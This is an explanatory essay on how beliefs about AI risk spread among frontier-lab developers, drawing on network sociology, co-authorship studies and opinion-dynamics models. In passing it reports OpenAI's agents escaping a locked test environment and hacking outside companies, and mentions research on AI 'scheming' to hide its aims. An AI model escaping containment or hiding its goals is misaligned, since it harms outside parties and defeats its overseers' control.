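# How Views About Risk Spread Among AI Developers

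## Who the AI developers are and what agreement about risk means

A handful of companies, usually called frontier laboratories, train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The people who work there disagree about how dangerous their own products are or will become. Many of them know one another because they have shared an employer, written papers together or met at conferences. Views about risk spread through these contacts, and sociologists were studying how views spread among scientists long before the first large language model.

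### The laboratories and the size of the field

There is no official list of frontier laboratories. The July 2026 Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google does most of its frontier AI work in its subsidiary Google DeepMind. Longer lists usually add Elon Musk's xAI. The group is also changing, because Chinese developers' open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap.

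It is hard to say how many senior researchers steer these companies, because no public count seems to exist and "senior" has no fixed meaning. It is clearer that they are in short supply. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying that "there aren't enough researchers to go around" and that individual researchers therefore have a lot of power.

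People who work full time on AI safety are easier to count, though only roughly. An estimate from September 2025 put them at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from about 400 three years earlier. About 600 were in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The compiler listed organisations, looked at their websites and guessed how many staff at each worked on safety. Some people at the listed organisations disputed the counts. One thought his Berkeley centre had closer to 18 technical researchers than the 10 listed, and another thought perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people listed for his Cambridge centre worked on the risks in question. More seriously, the method misses anyone who does safety research at an organisation not labelled as a safety organisation.

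Most of the roughly 620 technical staff in that count work outside the frontier laboratories. About 90, or one in seven, work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement on pacing AI development. Even if the 2025 count for the companies was three or four times too low, most of those who signed probably did not work on safety.

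### Which risks are in dispute

Developers argue mainly about three risks, and Axios describes a 2026 case of each. The first is misuse, which means people using a capable system for harm, such as breaking into computer networks. In April, Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The second is loss of control, which means that a system does things its operators did not ask for and cannot easily stop. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies.

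The last of the three is AI that speeds up AI research. If AI systems do more and more of the building of their successors, progress could become too fast for anyone to check. Anthropic said in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might be approaching the point of building its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

A developer can take one of these risks seriously and dismiss the others, so people with quite different worries will all agree that "AI is risky." Estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI vary enormously. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, has put it at 99%, while Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, holds that it is effectively zero.

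Before 2015, AI risk worried only a small circle, mostly philosophers and mathematicians at places like the Future of Humanity Institute, which opened at Oxford in 2005. Most academics long regarded the subject as "very fringe", according to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 brought the subject to a wider group of AI researchers and led to an open letter with thousands of signatures. OpenAI started that December, Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, and Anthropic in 2021. By the summer of 2026, the concern had reached the heads of AI companies. On June 4, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing development, which Axios describes as a first for a frontier laboratory. In July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,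 told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down.

### Four things people call consensus

Whether the developers now agree depends on what counts as agreement. People use the word "consensus" for at least four different things. A private belief is what a researcher thinks about a risk. A stated position is what a researcher tells others, whether in a team meeting or an interview. A collective statement is a text that many people sign, such as an open letter. A norm is a rule of conduct that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of anyone who breaks it.

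Marta, an invented researcher, trains large models at a frontier laboratory. She thinks there is a one in five chance that her company will lose control of a system within ten years, but she has told only one friend. On a conference panel, she says that the problems are hard but that good engineering will solve them. She says this partly because her colleagues all seem relaxed and she does not want to be the odd one out. A few months later, she signs an open letter to ask governments to prepare for a slowdown. The letter includes no probabilities. A colleague who puts the chance of losing control at one in a hundred also signs, because he worries about hackers.

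Her laboratory also has a custom that nobody starts a large training run before the safety team reviews it. Marta thinks the review catches nothing, but she submits her runs anyway because people would think badly of her if she skipped it.

A pollster who promised Marta anonymity would describe her as alarmed, while a journalist who had only the panel to go on would describe her as calm. Anyone reading the list of signatures would think she and her colleague agreed, although their estimates differ by a factor of twenty. A visitor who watched them work would conclude that both believe in safety reviews. Each of these observers would be right about what they saw but wrong to report it as what AI developers believe.

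Consensus, strictly speaking, means that most of a community privately believes the same thing. When only their stated positions match, "public agreement" is the better term. Axios therefore overstated the case somewhat when it wrote that America's AI architects were "converging on a chilling consensus". Its evidence was a list of signatures and a set of public remarks, which may well reflect what people think but are primarily evidence of public agreement. There was also no norm of slowing down yet, since the signatories themselves said that no laboratory could risk doing so alone.

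Private belief is the hardest of the four to observe. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) used 17 semi-structured interviews with safety experts to find out which views were widely shared and which were fringe. Interviews were necessary because many of the ideas were missing from the literature and existed only "in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI labs and coworking spaces".

### The invisible college

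Lunchtime conversation is close to what the sociologist Diana Crane described in *Invisible Colleges* (1972). She took the term from Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, who had argued in 1963 that scientists cope with the flood of new papers by gathering in small unofficial groups. Harvey's *Social Research Glossary* (2012) quotes both at length. Price's groups have at most around a hundred members, about as many as personal contact can hold together. The members send each other drafts long before publication and travel a circuit of research centres and summer schools, so within a few years everybody who matters has worked with everybody else.

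Crane's own definition is simpler: "a communication network of a subgroup of researchers within a research area". She studied 102 authors in mathematics and 221 in rural sociology, using questionnaires and publication records. She found that a few highly productive people linked separate groups of collaborators and had recruited and influenced many of the others. From this she suggested that "consensus concerning a paradigm for an area may emerge from a small group", which then passes it on to the rest. (A paradigm is the set of assumptions and model solutions that a field takes for granted.) This suggestion bears directly on AI developers. Looking back in *How Scientists Communicate*, Crane (1989) called her model "highly speculative" because her data were limited and came from a single point in time, though she thought later studies had mostly borne it out.

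Members of an invisible college need to be in contact, but they don't have to agree. AI developers meet the contact requirement rather well. They have their circuit of conferences and shared offices, and much of what they think about risk never reaches print. They fit less well on size, since the safety field alone is about ten times Price's limit. There are probably several overlapping colleges, and the heads and chief scientists of the laboratories might form one. Loyalty is the other difficulty. Price's scientists were more loyal to the group than to the institution that paid them. Belfield points out that almost everyone in the AI community is an employee, and the employers are now commercial rivals with secrets to keep.

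Crane also contrasted the invisible college with what she called a school, whose disciples accept a leader's ideas uncritically, start their own journal to avoid hostile referees and reject outside influence. She compared schools to religious sects, and critics of the AI safety community have made the same comparison. In Transformer, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, likens the suspicion academics felt to how one feels about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions for *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises their findings that close-knit networks and shared jargon give the group influence, and that there is a risk of monoculture. This is some way short of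 a sect. On Crane's account, the test is whether ideas from outside still reach the community and change anyone's mind.

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, objected that the questionnaires and citation counts sociologists use to find such groups pick up only what scientists can put into words. Much of what scientists know is tacit, more like a skill or a language than a set of facts, and people often forget where they got an idea. His example was physicists trying to build a new type of gas laser, where the test of whether knowledge had passed from one laboratory to another was whether the laser worked. Judgement about AI risk is probably partly tacit too, but there is no comparable test of whether it is right. Someone who has watched many training runs may have a feel for which odd behaviour is a bug and which is a warning, and may pass it on to the person at the next desk without either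 of them noticing.

### The epistemic community

The other idea asks for more. Peter Haas, in his *Introduction* (1992) to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, wanted to explain how experts influence governments that face problems they do not understand, such as damage to the ozone layer. An epistemic community, in his definition, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members must share four things:

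- principled beliefs, meaning values that give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problem and what would relieve it;
- notions of validity, the criteria by which they judge whether a claim in their field holds up;
- a common policy enterprise, a set of practices aimed at the problem.

Haas used the first two to tell epistemic communities from other groups.

| | Causal beliefs shared | Causal beliefs not shared |
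|---|---|---|
| **Principled beliefs shared** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| **Principled beliefs not shared** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators and bureaucratic agencies |

Under this scheme, economists as a whole are a profession, but the Keynesians among them may be an epistemic community. He also distinguished epistemic communities from interest groups by how they would act if the evidence turned against their causal beliefs. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would continue.

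Belfield, who worked at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, argued that the AI community meets the definition. He said it had a "strong set of shared causal beliefs and notions of validity" and common policy projects. But he included academics and campaigners as well as company researchers, and his main examples were the campaign against autonomous weapons, the drafting of ethical principles and employee protests. People can agree that a machine should not choose whom to kill and still disagree about whether a future system might escape its makers' control. Belfield also left open whether the community would stay cohesive.

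Of the four, the policy enterprise is the easiest to find among the frontier developers of 2026, at least among those who signed the July statement. Shared causal beliefs are much harder to find, since some serious people put the probability of the same catastrophe at 99% and others put it near zero. Developers may also differ in their notions of validity, because the argument is largely about systems that nobody has built yet. A researcher who trusts benchmarks, for example, may give little weight to a forecasting platform.

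The label fits the narrower AI safety community better, and Ahmed and colleagues use it for that group. They describe a community with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and in longtermism, the view that the far future matters greatly in ethics. They distinguish it from the "AI ethics" community, which puts present-day harms first. The line between the AI safety community and the developers is blurred, though. Frazier (2024) observes in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that membership rests on shared concerns, with no formal procedure for joining, and he thinks several people who build AI systems likely qualify.

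Arguably, the definition never required so much unity. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, studied the American experts who developed the idea of nuclear arms control, a standard example of an epistemic community, and found several factions that shared common ground against their rivals. By that standard, a community that agrees AI needs outside checks but disagrees about how likely the risks are might also qualify. An epistemic community also doesn't have to succeed in influencing policy. Kalish (2025), in *Existential Risk*, found that the AI safety movement had many attributes of an epistemic community between 2015 and 2024 but won no lasting influence on policy in the United States or China, which he attributed to great-power competition.

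Even on the generous reading, the frontier laboratories seem at most to contain part of an epistemic community, within a larger profession that shares its methods but only some of its beliefs. Haas noted that such a community gives its members moral support for beliefs that may be unpopular elsewhere, but also discourages them from retracting them.

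## Who is connected to whom

Sociologists use "tie" to mean a lasting contact between two people through which views can pass. AI developers have at least six kinds of tie: they write papers together, move between one another's employers, train in the same programmes, argue on the same web forums, take money from the same funders and see each other socially. People share different things through each kind. For example, co-authors mostly share methods and standards of evidence, while friends may share doubts that they would not put in print. Researchers have measured co-authorship far better than the other ties because it leaves a public record, but another kind of tie probably does more to spread views about risk.

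### Co-authorship

Co-authors have to agree on what they saw, but they can all be wrong if everyone in their circle expected to see it. Transformer quotes a paper on "scheming", in which an AI system hides its aims from the people who run it. The paper complained that most reports of scheming came from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a tight-knit community that thought superhuman AI might be close. It warned that such researchers would read too much into odd behaviour, as researchers on ape language had done 50 years earlier.

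Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped who writes papers with whom to find out how far the AI safety community had separated from the AI ethics community. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and kept every paper that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". In a trial on hand-labelled papers, the keywords had false positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics, so they used a language model to check each title and abstract and remove papers on other subjects. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

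Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its matched keywords that were safety keywords rather than ethics keywords. They classed papers that scored 1 as pure safety (2,874 papers), those that scored 0 as pure ethics (2,959), and the rest as mixed (609). They scored each author in the same way, from all of that author's papers together.

They then dropped everyone who had only one paper in the set. These people are connected only to their co-authors on that paper, so including them would make the network too sparse to analyse, and the results would partly reflect how many one-time authors each field has. This left 4,564 authors, about 22% of the total.

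Homophily is the tendency of people to form ties with those who already resemble them. Roytburg and Miller measured it as the share of co-author ties that join two people in the same community. The share was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. If the two communities were equally large and people picked co-authors at random, the overall share would be about half. The observed overall share was also significantly higher than in networks where they shuffled the labels or rewired the ties at random.

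However, some of the 83% comes from the method. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written a paper together, because it would have added the same label to both their records. So every tie across the divide must involve someone with a mixed record, and just over half of the 4,564 authors have one. The percentages seem consistent only if Roytburg and Miller assigned each mixed author to one side, but they don't explain how in their definition of the measure. More generally, writing together gives people similar labels, which raises the figure, and shuffling the labels does not correct for this. The divide is probably real, but 83% is best treated as a high estimate.

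Roytburg and Miller also looked for the people who link the two communities. For pairs of a safety author and an ethics author, they traced the shortest chain of co-authors between them and counted how many of these chains ran through the best-connected authors. The top 1%, or about 46 people, carried 58% of them. The top 5%, about 228 people, carried 88%. (The abstract attributes a similar figure to 5% of papers, but the results count authors.)

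| | Chains through the top 1% of authors | Chains through the top 5% of authors |
|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 58.0% | 88.1% |
| Same network, labels shuffled | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Ties rewired at random | 38.3% | 77.0% |

Roytburg and Miller conclude that the exchange between safety and ethics depends on a few brokers and would collapse without them. The shuffled network suggests instead that most chains run through a few authors in any network where those authors are very prolific, whatever the communities are. The real labels add only five percentage points to the share of chains that run through the top 1% of authors, and two points to the share for the top 5%. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share that ran through the top 1% fell to zero in both networks. The removal did leave the communities somewhat more separate, as homophily rose to 85.8%, and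 to 90.7% after 400 authors were removed.

The distances are just as ambiguous. Of safety–ethics pairs, 16.9% were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But the figure was only 15.0% for pairs within ethics, compared with 23.6% for pairs within safety. So an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

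A bigger limitation is that keywords show what a paper is about but not what its authors believe. Someone can study how users trick a chatbot into breaking its rules and still think talk of catastrophe is silly. The data also leave out preprints, journals and companies' technical reports, and since about 2022 the frontier laboratories have restricted what their staff publish. Even a perfect record of co-authorship would miss people who argue every week but never write together, and it would not show which co-author had persuaded the other.

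Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024), in *The AI Community Building the Future?*, studied collaboration among around 100,000 developers on the Hugging Face Hub, a platform where people share AI models. They found a small core of prolific contributors, while 89% of the developers had not worked with anyone else on a model there. Those developers did not learn their views about risk from collaborators on the platform.

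### Changing jobs

People who change employers take their judgement and contacts with them. If Collins was right that much of what scientists know never gets written down, a team should get more from a new colleague than from reading papers, including a sense of which warnings that colleague's old employer took seriously.

Transformer traces one cluster of such moves. A founder and several researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, came from frontier laboratories. METR has also hired from funding and recruiting organisations linked to effective altruism. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had founded. Christiano later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of safety work. Jacob Hilton, who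 now runs the Alignment Research Center, also came from OpenAI.

One or two introductions can connect a developer, the people who test the developer's models, a government office and a major donor. Transformer's sources said that people generally handle these relationships in good faith, but the moves create at least the appearance of conflicts of interest. These examples are too few to show how common such careers are. A count of moves between the laboratories, with the date of each, would be much more useful.

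### Training programmes and forums

Newcomers often enter the field through a training programme. The best known is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Mentors give students a problem to work on, a way to approach it and introductions to possible employers. Mentors also choose their students, usually from people who already want to work on AI safety.

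Much of the recruiting into AI safety reaches people who are already alike. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that many of the people drawn to the field had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. They read the same few books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Many then used 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, whose job board listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic as ways to reduce existential risk. *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game*, written for people who recruit for the field, describes the usual reasoning as a "classic EA pyramid scheme argument", in which bringing in "two other people like me" multiplies your impact. The writer objects that if everybody recruited, nobody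 would do the research. Recruiting this way will also make the field more uniform, even if nobody in it persuades anyone else.

After the courses, people share arguments, vocabulary and quick criticism on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. A good post can establish an unknown writer's reputation. Some researchers publish there first because publishing a paper at a conference takes months. To join the Alignment Forum, a person must earn the trust of existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. When David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they avoid ordinary academic venues, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

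### Money and friendship

Funders mainly spread views about which questions deserve work. Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups concerned with advanced AI. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which reports the figure. A donor of that size can change what a field studies without changing anyone's beliefs. Transformer gives the example of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what goes on inside a model. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it misguided and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave more practical reasons why academics had joined in: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Neither account proves that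 funders caused the surge, since people may also have taken up the subject because the early results were interesting.

Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors took a term off teaching with money from the FTX Future Fund, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange that later went bankrupt. Ahmed said the professors regarded the money as just another grant and did not look into the ideas behind it.

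Friendship is perhaps the most important tie, and the hardest to study because friends talk without anyone taking notes. According to Transformer, it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues and lovers in their own office or in a frontier laboratory. Qureshi writes that the writer Jasmine Sun went to AI researchers' parties and conferences and interviewed them off the record to learn what they believe.

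People who meet this way may still disagree. In October 2026, Marketplace, an American radio programme, visited a picnic in a San Francisco park. The organiser had picked the park because it lies between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, and he hoped that people from the laboratories could "just meet at a park in between them and work out a deal". A couple of dozen people came over the afternoon. One researcher said that safety was an engineering problem, and the protester she was sitting with strongly disagreed. He wanted all advanced AI development to stop, while she favoured better security and an internationally agreed slowdown. None of the guests Marketplace quotes works at either laboratory.

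### The study of an "epistemic culture"

In a 2024 study in *First Monday*, Ahmed and colleagues tried to describe how several of these ties work together. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, lists the study's four "sites" as online community-building (forums and career advice), forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

Their main claim is that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They illustrate it with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows debates on the forums and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In her spare time she reads forum posts about making such models safer. If she then posts her own research, it will help draw in the next student. Forecasts and prizes presumably contribute to this too, since a forecast that dangerous AI is near gives people a reason to join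 now and a prize pays them to write more. On Overthink, Ahmed said that people post much of this research without peer review and build on one another's work very quickly because they feel it is so urgent. She added that the community has its own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations, which bring its ideas to journalists and policymakers.

The study grew out of a concern about money. Ahmed told Hendrix that she had known the community for years as a close-knit group at the edge of academic events in Berkeley, and that in 2022 she wanted to see what FTX's millions would do for it. She also thinks the community discloses too little, and she and her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's links to effective altruism.

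Ahmed is a critic, but some of her reporting is evidence against simple indoctrination. She found most of the people she interviewed earnest, and not all of them considered themselves effective altruists. Over the years she repeatedly met people wearing the movement's branded clothing who told her "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." Émile Torres, who spent ten years in these circles and now attacks them, told Hendrix that some contacts at DeepMind reject the worldview that Torres thinks gave rise to the company.

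People inside the community have defended its habits, though mostly without reference to the study. When someone posted the study's abstract on one of the community's forums, a reader objected that the main point was hard to find. The more serious defence is speed: Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that this is like three years anywhere else. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was vetting applicants for his team, said it was "just so much easier" to take on people he already knew. Krueger concedes more, and has written that some of the claims LessWrong has endorsed lead established academics to regard its members as overconfident beginners.

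Ahmed and colleagues' loop would also describe most sciences, since universities train the people who write for the journals, but journals usually send papers to reviewers the author did not choose. The loop could also operate without changing anyone's views, if each forum post attracts readers who were already inclined to agree with it.

### Influence or selection

Two connected people may agree because one changed the other's mind (influence) or because they connected after finding that they already agreed (selection). *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) starts from the question parents ask, "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Suppose Ian would jump after Joey. Joey may have inspired him, or they may have become friends because both like jumping off bridges. They may also have met on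 a roller coaster and share a taste for danger that nobody has measured. Or the bridge may be collapsing, in which case jumping is sensible.

The difference between these explanations matters if someone stops Joey, because that would keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey influences Ian. But without an experiment, the data may look the same under every explanation.

Their proof applies easily to worry about AI. Let *Y* be whether a person is worried and *X* be some lasting, unrecorded trait, such as a cautious temperament. Assume that *X* affects both whom people befriend and whether they worry, and that friends don't influence each other. Suppose Ian and Joey are friends at a laboratory.

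1. Joey's worry last year is a clue to Joey's temperament.
2. Because the two are friends, Joey's temperament is a clue to Ian's.
3. Ian's temperament helps to determine whether Ian worries this year.

If Ian and Joey are connected because they have similar temperaments, Joey's worry last year predicts Ian's worry this year, just as it would if worry spread from one to the other. Controlling for Ian's own worry last year does not solve this problem, because it is only an imperfect measure of his temperament. More data of the same kind will not help either.

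Shalizi and Thomas also built a simulated network. They gave each person a random trait between 0 and 1 and made friendships more likely between similar people. The probability of friendship was one half for two people with the same trait and about 5% for two at opposite ends. Friends' past behaviour predicted a person's present behaviour, even though nobody in the simulation influenced anybody else. When only one of two people counted the other as a friend, the prediction was also stronger in one direction than the other. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler had treated this asymmetry as a sign of influence in their well-known study of how obesity spreads among friends.

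Social influence can also be mistaken for the effect of a shared background. Suppose physicists at a laboratory mostly befriend other physicists, and one of them becomes worried about AI for reasons unrelated to physics and convinces the rest. A survey would show that physicists worry more than their colleagues, and a reader might wrongly conclude that their training made them worry.

Friends' views can also change together because they are exposed to the same events, which *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls environmental confounding. In July 2026, developers at every laboratory heard about the escape of OpenAI's agents. If two friends were both more worried in August than in June, the news alone could explain both changes.

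Shalizi and Thomas suggest that a researcher can separate influence from selection by measuring the trait that makes people friends, or the part of it that shapes their views. For AI developers, that would mean finding out what they thought before they met. Asking them afterwards is a poor substitute, given what Collins found about how people remember the sources of ideas. *Big Picture AI Safety* asked its interviewees to answer from their own model of the world and avoid deferring to others, but they couldn't set aside influences they hadn't noticed.

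Selection and influence can both be at work in one person. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* is a web developer's account of entering the field. In late 2025 the writer was worried about what AI was doing to web design, and a recommendation algorithm showed them a video about a scenario called AI 2027. The existential risks in it gripped the writer "immediately". The writer then took an introductory course on effective altruism and by the end was sure of wanting to work on AI safety, partly out of concern about extreme concentrations of power. The worry came before any tie to the community, so it is selection. The choice of career, and perhaps the particular concern about power, came during the course and may well be influence.

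### How a laboratory can split without anyone changing their mind

If a laboratory has 100 staff, 40 of whom are worried about losing control of AI, and ten of the worried staff leave to found a new laboratory, the worried share falls from 40% to 33% at the old one and is 100% at the new one. A journalist who visited both might write that the old laboratory had grown complacent and the new one had become convinced of the danger, even though the same 40 people are worried as before.

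The split also makes worry look contagious. Before it, 39% of a worried person's colleagues were worried (39 of 99), compared with 40% for an unworried person, so an observer could infer essentially nothing about someone's views from their colleagues' views. After the split, the average worried person has 49% worried colleagues and the average unworried person 34%. A survey at that point would show a clear link between people's views and those of their colleagues, entirely because ten people changed jobs.

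The founding of Anthropic in 2021 resembles this example. A group who had left OpenAI started the company under Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, and his sister Daniela. At least some of them had been concerned about AI risk for years. In 2016, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, another founder, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Roytburg and Miller credit with turning the philosophers' worries into a technical research programme. They published these views five years before Anthropic existed, so working there can't have produced them.

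No survey of OpenAI's staff from before and after the departures seems to be public, so outsiders can't tell how far the share of worried people fell. The founders had also worked together for years, and they may each have arrived at OpenAI with a general concern about AI, then persuaded one another that OpenAI was the wrong place to act on it. In that case, selection would explain the first belief and influence would explain the second. Their departure may also have affected the people who stayed, since a resignation can be a public signal.

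Selection also continued after the company was founded. After 2021, graduates who were worried about AI risk and wanted to build frontier models could apply to a laboratory whose founders had left another over such concerns, an option that did not exist in 2019. 80,000 Hours listed the company's vacancies.

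## How contact changes a researcher's estimate of risk

Selection probably accounts for much of the agreement within any one laboratory, but people in contact also change one another's minds. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have built formal models of how this happens. The models differ mainly in whether people learn their contacts' opinions, decisions or experimental results. Their predictions also differ on whether a group will end up agreeing and whether it will be right. None of the models was designed for AI risk, so applying them to it requires checking where their assumptions fail.

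### Averaging opinions

The statistician Morris DeGroot published one of the simplest models in 1974. Everyone starts with an estimate. In each round, people hear their contacts' current estimates and replace their own with a weighted average of what they heard and what they already thought:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*)

Here *x*ⱼ(*t*) is person *j*'s estimate in round *t*, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*. Each person's weights add up to 1 and never change.

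Suppose three researchers, A, B and C, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%, 10% and 40%. A and C both talk to B but never to each other. A and C each give equal weight to their own estimate and B's. B gives half the weight to B's own estimate and a quarter each to A's and C's.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| 1 | 6% | 15.5% | 25% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 15.5% | 20.3% |
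| 3 | 13.1% | 15.5% | 17.9% |
| Eventually | 15.5% | 15.5% | 15.5% |

The gap between A and C halves every round, and the group settles at 15.5%. If C, who starts at 40%, swaps places with B and sits in the middle, the group settles at 23%. With A in the middle, it settles at 13.5%. The plain average of the three starting estimates is 17.3% in every case, and nobody has learned anything new about AI, so the results differ only because a different person is in the middle.

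There is a faster way to calculate these numbers. Each person's starting estimate has a fixed weight in the final consensus. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) interprets this weight as the person's social influence. The weights form the left eigenvector of the table of *w*'s with eigenvalue 1, so one more round of averaging leaves them unchanged. A's influence must therefore equal half of itself plus a quarter of B's, which makes it half of B's. C's influence is also half of B's. Since the influences sum to 1, they are ¼, ½ and ¼, and the consensus is ¼ × 2 + ½ × 10 + ¼ × 40 = 15.5.

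Averaging can bring a large group's estimates close to the truth. According to the survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), the economists Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson showed that this happens if people's starting estimates scatter around the truth and nobody has too many contacts. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) describes this limit on contacts as a form of egalitarianism.

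Averaging people's estimates of risk is more likely to reduce error when no one has outsized influence and people don't all err in the same direction. AI developers probably meet neither condition. A few people, such as the heads and chief scientists of the laboratories, have far more listeners than anyone else. People who entered the field through the same few books and courses may well share the same error, which averaging would not correct.

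Homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, slows the process down. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) reports Golub and Jackson's finding that homophily determines how fast a group converges. If safety researchers mostly talk to each other, they will agree among themselves long before they agree with anyone else. Someone who observed the group only once, halfway through, would see two camps and could not tell that they were slowly merging.

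The people in DeGroot's model keep poor track of where opinions come from. When A hears B's 15.5% in the second round, part of that figure comes from A's own 2%, but A treats it as new information. Someone who refuses to change their estimate also has enormous influence on the others, whether or not they have better evidence. If C puts all the weight on C's own view, A and B drift up to 40%. If A does the same as well, A stays at 2%, C stays at 40%, and B settles at 21%.

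The biggest problem is that averaging can never raise a group's highest estimate or lower its lowest, so the range of estimates can't widen. No choice of weights can therefore explain how people who started out close together came to disagree, unless something outside the group influenced them.

### Copying decisions

People often see what a colleague decided but not how sure the colleague was. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in 1992 how this can lead to an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and stop acting on their own evidence.

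In a simple model, researchers decide one after another whether loss of control is a serious risk. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer 60% of the time. Each also sees all the earlier decisions, and anyone who finds the two answers equally likely follows their own evidence.

1. The first researcher has nothing else to go on and follows the private evidence.
2. The second can work out what evidence the first had. If the second's own evidence agrees with it, the decision is easy. If it disagrees, the second is evenly torn and follows the private evidence. Either way, the decision reveals what the second researcher knew.
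3. If the first two decided the same way, the third has two pieces of evidence on one side and at most one on the other, and therefore copies them. The fourth learns nothing from the third's decision and is in the same position, as is everyone afterwards. A cascade has begun.
4. If the first two decided differently, their evidence cancels out, and the third starts afresh.

The chance that the first two are both right is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the chance that they are both wrong is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. In the remaining cases they split and the process restarts. So the share of cascades that are wrong is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36), or about 31%. (If people who were torn tossed a coin instead, it would be about 37%.)

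This is a little better than one person deciding alone, who would be wrong 40% of the time, but much worse than a large group could do. If 101 researchers each voted on their own evidence, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time. In the model, a cascade begins by the tenth person about 97% of the time, and once it begins, later decisions add no information.

Cascades are also fragile because so little evidence supports them. Two matching decisions are right 69% of the time, so a newcomer with more reliable evidence should ignore them. A striking public event could lead everyone to ignore earlier decisions at the same time. If a cascade of complacency existed among developers before July 2026, news of the escape of OpenAI's agents could have ended it.

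But the model depends on people seeing only each other's decisions. If the second researcher tells the third "I was torn", or gives an estimate of 12%, much less information is lost. AI researchers do tell each other such things, at lunch and on forums, so their considered estimates of risk probably don't form a pure cascade. Cascades seem more likely where outsiders see only a decision, such as which job someone took or whether they signed an open letter, though people may also wait to sign until enough others have signed for it to feel safe.

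The researchers in the 1992 model know that a copied decision adds no information, but real people may count ten copies as ten opinions. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* studies people who make roughly this mistake. In its model, early movers have too much influence, and the group can end up wrong or permanently divided. The number of links also affects the outcome, which it doesn't in DeGroot averaging on large networks. A graduate student in 2010 who saw many professors ignore AI risk could easily have mistaken this for many independent judgements, when perhaps most of the professors had never looked into it.

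### Learning from shared experiments

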